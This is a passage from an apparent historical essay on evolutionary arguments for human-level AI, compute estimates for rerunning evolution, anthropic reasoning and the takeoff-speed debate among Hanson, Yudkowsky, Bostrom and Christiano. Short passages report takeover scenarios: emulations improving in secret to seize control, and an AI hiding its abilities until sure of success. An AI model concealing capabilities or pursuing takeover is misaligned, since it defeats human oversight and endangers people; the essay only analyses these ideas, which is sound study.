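Bostrom used Moravec's figure as the lower end of a range in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). For the upper end he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, about six doublings short of the lower figure and sixteen short of the upper one. Assuming that speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

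These dates were also about right. Bostrom wrote in a 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ in the second half of the 2010s. He was less accurate about software, guessing that by about 2012 neuroscientists might understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them.

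His optimism rested partly on evolution. Our ancestors pulled ahead of other apes in a relatively short time, so natural selection cannot have added much detailed new content to the cortex. Experiments suggested the same. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets, that area became sensitive to visual features. If the cortex is a fairly general learning system, an engineer has less to copy. But the specification for that system was hard to discover, even if it is short.

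The range of hardware estimates did not narrow either. In the same 2005 postscript, Bostrom scaled up a planned simulation of 10,000 detailed neurons and got about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for a whole brain. His earlier count of 10¹¹ neurons would give 2 × 10²⁰. In 2008 he added that he had meant only to outline a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought it less than 50% likely.

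Moravec suggested from the growth of hardware that engineers were already retracing evolution. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he compared the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems over 570 million years with the bits of memory in large computers since 1940. Computers grew as much in a decade as nervous systems had in 100 million years, so he wrote that "we seem to be re-evolving mind" at ten million times the original speed. He expected robots with the computing power of lizards, then mice, monkeys and finally people, and thought this route needed no great theories. His comparison covers only size and, like de Garis's count of bit flips, leaves out the programs.

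### Two versions of the argument

Chalmers reduces the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, we can produce AI before long. He inserts "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both, so that anyone who thinks evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck must reject the first. By "before long" he means within centuries. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than one half, but in 2010 he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so he distrusted forecasts based on hardware.

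In a 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci attacked an earlier talk by Chalmers. He thought speed was not the problem, because fast computers had not become intelligent, and Chalmers would largely accept this. Pigliucci's complaint that Chalmers mixed up natural selection, artificial selection and evolution in a virtual world is more useful, because breeding a mind in a simulation and designing one are different projects that need different evidence.

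Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate the two. Their "argument from problem difficulty" leaves the engineers' method open:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
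5. Therefore engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

Their "argument from evolutionary algorithms" has the engineers repeat the search itself:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is non-hard for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much optimisation as natural selection carried out on the way to us.
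4. Therefore evolutionary algorithms will before long produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

The version of the argument from problem difficulty needs separate support for the step from what evolution could do to what engineers can do. In the slides for his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution and relatively easy for people. But evolution produced self-replicating cells more than three billion years ago, and nobody had made one from simple chemicals when Shulman and Bostrom wrote. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough faith in AI researchers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because that person already believes researchers could solve even problems that defeat blind search.

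### The cost of rerunning evolution

The other version depends on a quantity that researchers can at least try to calculate. Shulman and Bostrom leave out most of evolution's work, because engineers can power machines with electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They start with nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old.

Counting animals would understate the computation needed, because scoring a candidate mind would plausibly require simulating its brain as it develops and learns. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in all. Another factor of ten, to cover all other animals, brings the total to 10²⁵. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in all, a negligible share of the total.

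To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than real time, which takes as much computing power as simulating 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neurons in real time. Multiplying this number by the computation each neuron needs, which the paper states for each kind of model, gives the required speed in the last column.

| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the whole run |
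|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Detailed model that divides each neuron into compartments | 1.2 billion to 12 billion | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lowest figure their stated factors allow is 10³⁴, a thousand times higher than the one they give. A total of 10³¹ would mean simulating a neuron with one operation every 1,000 seconds, and nothing in the paper supports that.

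The difference affects the paper's comparison with Moore's law, the long-running trend of falling computing costs. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, a machine would reach 10³¹ FLOPS in about 100 years, 10³⁴ in about 120 and 10⁴⁴ in nearly 190. The paper concludes that a century of progress would not be enough, which is borderline with the published lower figure and clearer with the corrected one.

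A later estimate, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's evolution anchor, is close to the corrected figure. The anchor, which Sempere (2022) examines in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, is about 10⁴¹ operations, and a year at 10³⁴ FLOPS is about 3 × 10⁴¹. Both calculations assume that very small animals did most of the computing, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

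In a comment on *Superintelligence reading group 3*, part of an online discussion of a later book by Bostrom, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a successful rerun of evolution would be worth at least $500 billion. That would pay for about 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, or 10²⁰ FLOPS, which is 10 to 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less than the rerun would need. After thirty-five more years of hardware progress at the current rate, the same money would still fall short by 5 to 15 orders of magnitude.

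An engineer would not have to copy natural selection's mistakes, however, and Shulman and Bostrom describe many of them:

- Natural selection does not aim at intelligence, and a larger brain uses energy and delays maturity, so it can lower an animal's fitness.
- In dangerous surroundings most animals die before the ability to learn can repay its cost.
- Much selection goes into unrelated traits, such as the endless contest between parasites and immune systems.
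- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and evolution cannot use the fact that certain mutations tend to have similar effects.
- A population can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, where an engineer would notice the problem and change the search.

An engineer could also select candidates using a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom think all these measures would reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they admit that they cannot say whether it would be "5 or 10 or 25". A reduction of 5 would lower the corrected range to between 10²⁹ and 10³⁹ FLOPS, far beyond any computer in 2012. A reduction of 25 would lower it to between 10⁹ and 10¹⁹, and an ordinary home computer could manage the low end of that range. The answer therefore depends on the size of this unknown reduction rather than on the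 careful count of neurons.

The estimate also leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings. Animals evolved in the real world, but a programmer must simulate one, and simulating it down to the molecule would be infeasible. Using real robots would avoid the simulation but tie the search to real time, so important stages could take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom reply that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. This is plausible, but somebody would have to design that environment and supply the fitness function that de Garis lacked. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the argument from evolutionary algorithms probably fails unless the computation required can be reduced enormously, which leaves the argument from problem difficulty.

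### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both versions assume that because human intelligence evolved, it was not very hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possible universes. In one, where intelligence is "non-hard", small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligence like ours. In the other, where it is "hard", workable designs are so rare that only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it.

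The inhabitants of the successful planets in both universes would look back and find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, since planets where evolution failed have no observers. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it in bats and dolphins is evidence that it is fairly easy. Our own intelligence does not provide the same kind of evidence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligence.

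How much this weakens the argument depends on how to reason from the fact of our own existence, which is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom explain the main positions with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some reference class of observers, here everyone God created. All of them are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.

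The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you learn your room number, SIA makes tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Your room number then favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

SSA and SIA give very different answers about evolution. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA gives no reason to prefer either universe, because all such beings in both come from planets where evolution succeeded. SIA makes the non-hard universe 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it has that many times more planets with observers like us. Even evidence favouring the hard universe by a trillion trillion to one would make almost no difference.

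Some details weaken SIA's support for the scenarios in which intelligence evolves most easily. We appeared late in our planet's life and see no sign of aliens, which would be odd if intelligence arose quickly everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom also consider whether advanced civilisations might simulate huge numbers of people with experiences like ours. The number of such people would depend mainly on how much computing material the civilisations controlled, so beyond some point, more civilisations would not mean more observers. Intelligence could then be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

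SIA would save the evolutionary argument almost regardless of what biologists discover, which is a reason to distrust SIA. It also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. People who reject SIA because of that conclusion need evidence from the history of life to support the evolutionary argument.

### What the history of life can still show

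The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened twice or in another branch of the evolutionary tree. The octopuses and crows that Moravec cites are therefore better evidence than our own existence that intelligence is easy to evolve. According to Shulman and Bostrom, our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Our lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. In each case complex learning and tool use developed separately, so the path from a worm's nervous system to a crow's abilities probably did not require extraordinary luck.

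Luck may still have played a part. Nervous systems evolved only once, and the common ancestor may have had some inconspicuous feature that made its nervous system easy to extend, much as animals with very different eyes all inherited the same light-sensitive proteins. A crow's brain may work in a way that cannot scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program cannot grow into a general thinker. The step from crow to human could also be extremely hard, since no other species has independently reached the human level. That evidence is weakened by the possibility that the first species to get there takes over the niche and prevents others from following.

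The physicist Brandon Carter, whose work Shulman and Bostrom discuss, noticed that intelligence took roughly as long to appear on Earth as the planet stays habitable, though we have no reason to expect those two times to match. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would probably have appeared earlier. If it usually took far longer than a planet stays habitable, it would appear only on the few planets where it happened to evolve in time, as it did on ours. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare, which counts against the evolutionary argument.

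The same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there could have been. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we look only at the people who open all five. For them, the three hardest locks take about the same time, perhaps a quarter of an hour each, because anyone who spent longer on one would have failed. The time left over is about as long as the gap between hard locks, so a long time left over suggests that there were few hard locks.

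In Carter's model, a "hard step" is one that would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps in order by time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, so the share of civilisations that arise at least this early is 0.8ⁿ.

| Hard steps | Share of civilisations arising as early as ours |
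|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.001% |

The figure for seven hard steps is Hanson's, and Shulman and Bostrom head their discussion with the claim that there were fewer than eight. That claim is too definite, because an outcome with a 21% chance is not surprising. The model gives good evidence against dozens of hard steps but only weak evidence against eight or nine.

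It also suggests that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. In the model, the earlier hard steps fall at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years. If there were six of them, the chance that any fell in the last six million years is under 1%. Shulman concludes that hard steps probably came early, where they matter less to AI. Building a computer doesn't require reinventing multicellular life, and researchers can dissect an animal's nervous system instead of discovering its design from scratch.

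But one hard step would defeat the argument. The model limits the number of such steps but, as with the locks, can't be used to distinguish a step that would normally take 10 billion years from one that would take 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This leaves Shulman with three possibilities: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, there is a hard step between clever animals and people, or our wormlike ancestor was lucky enough to have a nervous system that could be extended. The evidence raises the probability of the first but doesn't rule out the others.

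More recent work questions whether there were any hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for complex cells, animals and people, and that each appeared fairly soon after conditions allowed it. They describe humans as having evolved "on time", rather than early or late.

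If they are right, our late arrival is little evidence of how difficult intelligence is to find, and engineers do not have to wait for a planet to change. Their proposal removes Carter's reason for thinking intelligence improbable, but it does not show that intelligence is probable. Mills is careful about this, and told Reuters that hard steps "may not actually exist" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*). The selection effect also applies to the environment, because we would find ourselves on a planet that had passed through the right conditions in the right order, however rare such planets are.

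### Beyond the human level

Even a sound evolutionary argument would support only human-level AI, because evolution has not produced anything more intelligent than us. To argue that AI will go beyond that level, Chalmers assumes that engineers will reach it by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to produce a more intelligent machine. He thinks artificial evolution would be extendible but brain emulation would not, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. According to a report in The New Atlantis on his 2009 talk, he called simulated evolution the most plausible way to surpass human level.

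He also needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that returns might diminish instead. In his example, a gain of 10% leads to one of 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains kept halving, the total would never exceed about 21%. We cannot learn from evolutionary history which pattern to expect, since no animal before us designed its successors.

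Bostrom's 1998 paper also has a separate argument for this stage, which doesn't rely on how humans evolved. Bostrom points out that a human-level AI would think twice as fast after one doubling of hardware speed, and that engineers could copy a skill from one machine to another without retraining.

Shulman and Bostrom's calculation can't be used to estimate how quickly evolved machines would surpass human intelligence. Their simulation runs a billion years of evolution in one year, so the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees would take a little over two days. It doesn't follow that another advance of that size would take about two more days, because selection for survival and reproduction need not favour one, and the six million years that led to us are no guide to how long it would take.

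## The argument over takeoff speed, 2008–2021

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for several weeks in blog posts about how quickly a machine would pass human intelligence. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI getting far ahead of everything else on Earth within weeks or hours.

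Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its effects would be enormous. Hanson thought they differed most over the chance that a single AI, written by programmers, would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. The scenario combines speed with what they called locality, meaning that one project leaves the rest of the world behind. Hanson was open to very fast growth, but he thought the whole economy would share in it.

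### Chimpanzees and chain reactions

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in design can greatly increase intelligence was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. By his figures, the two species share 95% of their DNA, and the human brain is only about four times as large, with much the same overall structure. Yet after a few million years of separate evolution, humans can build nuclear reactors, while chimpanzees cannot learn that Paris is the capital of France. He inferred that natural selection had not reached diminishing returns in improving brains, at least up to the human level. He also suggested, more tentatively, that general intelligence might have a threshold at which a few final adjustments produce a large gain. He admitted that the time since the two lineages split was long enough for many changes to accumulate, each making the next one easier.

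Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. He also argued that humans' lead over chimpanzees was so large because separate species do not exchange genes. A useful mutation in early humans could not spread to chimpanzees, so humans kept the whole benefit. Farming and industry spread by imitation, and the first farmers and manufacturers gained much smaller leads. AI companies can also copy one another. This is a good reply on locality, but it does not explain why such a modest change in the brain had such large effects.

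Yudkowsky also argued that an AI that understood its own program could improve the part of itself that makes improvements. Evolution had produced human brains, and human brains had produced technology, but the technology had not redesigned the brains. He compared this feedback to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If she reinvests it, the total grows exponentially, because its rate of growth is proportional to its size, d*y*/d*t* = *my*.

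He did not think feedback always leads to an explosion. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, whether the reaction grew depended on the average number of further fissions each fission caused. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died away, but at 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, its intensity doubled every two minutes.

Existing software was below the equivalent threshold. Yudkowsky imagined a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, working on its own code. Each pass would gain less than the one before, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, so a first gain of 20% might grow to no more than 25% in total. His real-world example was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. Eurisko could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules, and it won a championship in a war game against human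 players. Then it ran out of useful revisions. Yudkowsky thought it lacked "insight", the kind of abstract knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier, as calculus did for physics.

Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or improve extremely fast, because steady progress at a pace humans could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He argued that getting more hardware might also abruptly push a slowly improving AI into rapid self-improvement. He contrasted hominid brains, which took about five million years to grow fivefold, with a program that might spread to 5,000 times as many computers in five minutes.

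Hanson objected that an explosion in a mathematical model is weak evidence that one will happen. He imagined a company telling investors that a thousandfold return was quite possible because nearly all its models of demand showed either very slow or very fast growth. Such returns are extremely rare. Economies also contain many feedback loops, such as cheaper transport allowing more specialisation, which leads to better transport. Yet economies usually grow at a steady exponential rate, because people make the easiest improvements first. Yudkowsky answered that much of the drag on economies comes from taxes, regulation and the difficulty of running large organisations, none of which would hold back a single mind. Neither could measure the equivalent of Fermi's number for an AI.

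### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson based his own forecast on the history of growth. He identified four transitions to faster growth: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Growth was fairly steady between them. If the pattern continued, another transition was likely within a century. It would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month.

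That forecast is slow only by comparison with Yudkowsky's, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. The forecast also rests on very few transitions, and Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky objected to extending the trend at all. He argued that human brains, which had always run at the same speed, had produced all the recent growth, so the trend was no guide to what would happen once faster minds did the research. This is a strong objection to Hanson's doubling time, though it doesn't provide a better estimate.

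Hanson cited the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as evidence that growth would be broad. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But his team never became dramatically more productive than its rivals, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of users and builders. Yudkowsky thought the feedback had been too weak, because the mouse could not help design a better mouse and people still had to do most of the work.

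Hanson took the same view of minds, which he compared to cities. A city works well because people have got an enormous number of details right. Lenat had reached a similar conclusion after Eurisko and started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. If competence is mostly accumulated content, AI developers will gain by sharing it, and the industry will advance together. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc's entries as "fake knowledge", because a program can store a sentence without understanding it. He also argued that AIs with different designs could not easily exchange what they had learned.

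Language models have since supported parts of both positions. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture, yet training a general learning method on text has worked far better than entering facts by hand. Yudkowsky had criticised neural networks, which include today's language models, as a way to avoid understanding intelligence. But language models need a vast amount of human-made content, as Hanson expected, and several companies using similar methods have stayed fairly close to one another.

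### Emulations and the researchers who run on them

Hanson expected whole brain emulation to come before AI written by programmers, because he thought existing trends put emulation two to six decades away. Even if nobody understood how an emulation worked, its owners could run it on faster hardware, or train one copy in a new skill and make a million copies of it. Human workers take about twenty years to raise, but with emulations an economy could add workers as fast as it could make computers.

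Carl Shulman, who joined the debate as a guest, put the consequences for research into an equation:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Here *s* is the project's stock of knowledge, measured in years of work by a standard researcher, *h* is the amount of computing hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. *e* depends on *s* because the researchers work on making emulations more efficient.

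Suppose 2,000 people spend ten years, or 20,000 researcher-years, building the first affordable emulation. If the project then gets enough hardware to run a million emulated researchers at human speed, they will add another 20,000 researcher-years in about a week. The pace after that depends on *e*. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. If efficiency rises more slowly than knowledge, each doubling takes longer than the one before, however much hardware the project starts with.

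The equation treats a million researchers working for a week as equivalent to a small team working for ten years. Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt this elsewhere in Hanson and Yudkowsky, where he pointed out that a hundred times as many people achieve less than the original group would in a hundred times as many years, because each idea has to build on earlier ones. Faster emulations would partly solve that problem, but they would still have to wait for laboratory experiments and new chips.

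Improving the emulations may also require more understanding than copying them does. Hanson thought engineers could cut running costs by several orders of magnitude by trying shortcuts and checking that the emulated person stayed sane. Yudkowsky considered this a much stronger claim than saying emulation was possible. He argued that anyone who could simplify a mind that far without damaging it would know enough to upgrade it.

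Hanson and Shulman disagreed mainly about who would control the growth. Hanson expected the leading project to be no more than about a year ahead, since there are a limited number of ways to emulate a brain and news of a success would attract huge investment. He thought the leader would want to sell or rent out its emulations. If it kept them for its own research, it would lose the rent that others would have paid, so Hanson argued that using them would be no cheaper for the leader than for a customer.

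Shulman replied that until the leader chose to sell its technology, rivals would have to hire human researchers at human wages, and that waiting could make the technology much more valuable. He expected governments to seize any such project. He thought a state could fill its computers with copies of a few people whose loyalty it had tested exhaustively, and that this workforce could improve itself in secret and then take control of the world. Hanson found this paranoid and doubted that copies would stay united, noting that twins fight and ideological movements split.

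Shulman then based an objection on Hanson's own scenario, in which owners regularly shut down millions of emulations whose skills have gone out of date. He argued that any society able to make emulations accept this could also control an army of them. Hanson thought much milder measures would be enough, such as replacing old versions gradually and promising them retirement in a slow virtual world. They disagreed largely about politics and business, and a takeoff could be very fast under either view.

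According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008.

### Bostrom's rate relation

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom expressed the question of speed as a simple relation. The rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals the optimisation power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance:

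d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. People supply most of the effort at first, until a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the system supplies most of it.

Two cases show the effect of recalcitrance. Let *I* be the system's research output, with 1 equal to the output of the human team that built it. Assume that the crossover has passed and the system does all the work, so *O* = *I*. In the first case, recalcitrance stays at 1, so each additional unit of *I* takes as much work as the original team would do in a year. This gives d*I*/d*t* = *I*. In the second case, recalcitrance rises with the square of *I*, so doubling *I* makes the next unit four times as hard to gain. This gives d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*I*² = 1/*I*.

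| Years after crossover | *I* with constant recalcitrance | *I* with rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 4.6 |

With constant recalcitrance, output doubles about every eight months and exceeds 20,000 times the original team's output within ten years. With rising recalcitrance, the first doubling takes a year and a half, the second six years and the third 24 years. The system improves itself in both cases, so self-improvement alone does not guarantee a fast takeoff.

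Constant recalcitrance does not guarantee a fast takeoff, because the speed also depends on how high the recalcitrance is. If each unit of intelligence took 100 years of the original team's work instead of one, a doubling would take 69 years, while at a tenth of a year per unit it would take 25 days.

Growth is even more explosive if recalcitrance falls. Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review essay named after Bostrom's book, quotes an example that Yudkowsky first published in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles every two years until computers take over the research. Each doubling still requires two years of work, but the computers work twice as fast after each one, so the doublings take two years, then one year, six months, three months and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which time the speed would in theory be infinite, though physical limits would intervene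 first. By 2008 Yudkowsky found this way of putting it "horrifyingly naive", although he still thought the feedback mattered.

The relation also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that an AI must either stall or explode. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, output grows by the same amount every year. If it rises with the square root of *I*, growth accelerates, but each doubling takes longer than the last. A wide range of assumptions therefore leads to growth between these two extremes. Yudkowsky could reply that few of these cases would unfold over years rather than minutes or millennia, but that depends on the size of *R*, for which he had no measurement.

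Nobody else had one in 2014. Intelligence has no natural unit, and the choice of scale can change the result. If we measured the first case by the logarithm of research output, the same explosive growth would be a straight line. Bostrom's relation helps work out what a forecast assumes, but a forecaster still has to estimate *O* and *R* from evidence.

### A builder's reply

Goertzel had spent years trying to build general AI, including with de Garis in China, and he agreed with much of what Bostrom said about takeoff. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a technological singularity in 2045, but Goertzel expected the gap to be significantly less than 16 years. He also shared de Garis's view that human brains are nowhere near the most intelligent arrangement of matter that physics allows. But a gap of several years would still be a slow takeoff, so his agreement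 with Bostrom does little to support the idea of an overnight explosion.

Goertzel's criticism concerned what would follow. He thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky had shown that disastrous outcomes were possible and then discussed them as though they were likely. He also thought they treated the dangers of machines that single-mindedly maximise a reward as dangers of AI in general. He was more attracted to David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's concept of "open-ended intelligence", in which a mind organises and transforms itself in close contact with a complex, changing environment.

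If minds develop in that way, the environment may limit the speed of takeoff, because a system could not develop entirely inside a computer. Goertzel's experience is useful evidence of how AI research proceeds, with long periods of gradual work and occasional breakthroughs. But he could not learn from it the recalcitrance of a human-level system, since no one had built one.

### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

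Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who had earlier estimated what a rerun of evolution would be worth, became the main defender of a more gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic and military effects almost as great as those of the more powerful one. Growth will therefore have been accelerating for some time when the most powerful systems arrive.

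He made the claim testable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so people would notice it. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth would jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at around 30%.

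"Slow" is a misleading name for the takeoff Christiano described. He expected AI to have large effects earlier than in a fast takeoff, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of his argument, notes that even his continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. Unlike Hanson's argument, Christiano's does not need emulations or a series of past growth modes.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay in an online chat and then discussed it with Christiano. He accepted that every powerful AI would have a slightly weaker predecessor, but denied that the predecessor must have nearly as large an effect. Fermi's reactor, for example, was almost the same machine an hour before it first produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, used mostly existing techniques but broke the previous trend in performance.

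Neither example settles the matter. A reactor has a sharp physical threshold, and nobody knows whether intelligence has one. Go had attracted fairly small teams before DeepMind put much more talent and computing power into it, so part of AlphaGo's jump came from a sudden increase in investment. Such an increase is less likely in a field where many companies are already spending as much as they can.

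Yudkowsky also thought Christiano was wrong to look for a warning in economic growth. He expected world output to grow at about 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone. Weaker systems might be impressive without changing the economy much, because regulation and habit would keep them out. Even if an AI designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, patients would still have to wait for trials and approval. An AI might also hide its abilities until it was sure of succeeding, so a small gain in its ability to conceal itself would change its behaviour greatly.

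The point about regulation is a serious problem for Christiano's test. World output could grow slowly while AI capabilities improved smoothly, because businesses were slow to adopt the technology. The lack of a four-year doubling would then be poor evidence of a sudden jump in intelligence.

### Did human intelligence appear suddenly?

The hardest case for Christiano was the chimpanzee, which is only a slightly worse version of us but has had far less effect on the world. He replied that evolution selects for reproductive success, and by that measure the change from our common ancestor to us may have been gradual. The ability to build reactors was a by-product, and by-products can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for them. AI developers, however, want useful machines, so they will notice and exploit partial improvements in usefulness.

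Yudkowsky accepted that progress might look somewhat different when people were trying to make a system general. He also allowed that gradient descent had opened a more gradual path than the one evolution took, because it can learn shallow patterns from huge amounts of data. But he thought Christiano had given a reason why the human case might not apply, without showing that AI would behave differently. Evolution had selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brains could also do nuclear physics. A small set of genetic changes had therefore made a mind capable in an enormous number of new areas at once. AI researchers might find something similar before their weaker systems had spread through the economy.

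The human change also looks more or less sudden depending on the timescale. It was quick for evolution, but it took millions of years, and people then needed many thousands of years more to accumulate the knowledge needed to build a reactor. Hanson could attribute much of our lead to that accumulation, though Yudkowsky could answer that chimpanzees had as much time and did not accumulate such knowledge.

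In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, an online discussion of the critique, one commenter thinks such changes probably existed, since humans did evolve, and narrows the disagreement to whether human designers would fail to find their equivalents in AI. If researchers are constantly trying every simple change that might improve their systems, they will probably find the important ones while those systems are still weak, and the benefits will arrive gradually. A jump is more likely if the change depends on an idea nobody has had yet, as in Byrnes's forecast of a sharp takeoff without self-improvement.

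## Evolution against gradient descent in training neural networks, 2002–2026

De Garis evolved small networks and relied on people to design how they fitted together. Other researchers in neuroevolution wanted the search to find a network's structure as well as its weights. They succeeded with small networks, but developers train almost all of today's large ones, including language models, by gradient descent. The main reason is that each network tested gives an evolutionary algorithm very little information, and this problem gets worse as networks grow. Since 2025, however, several groups have improved language models with billions of weights by testing only about 30 random variants at a time, even though this problem had seemed to rule that out.

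### NEAT and the evolution of structure

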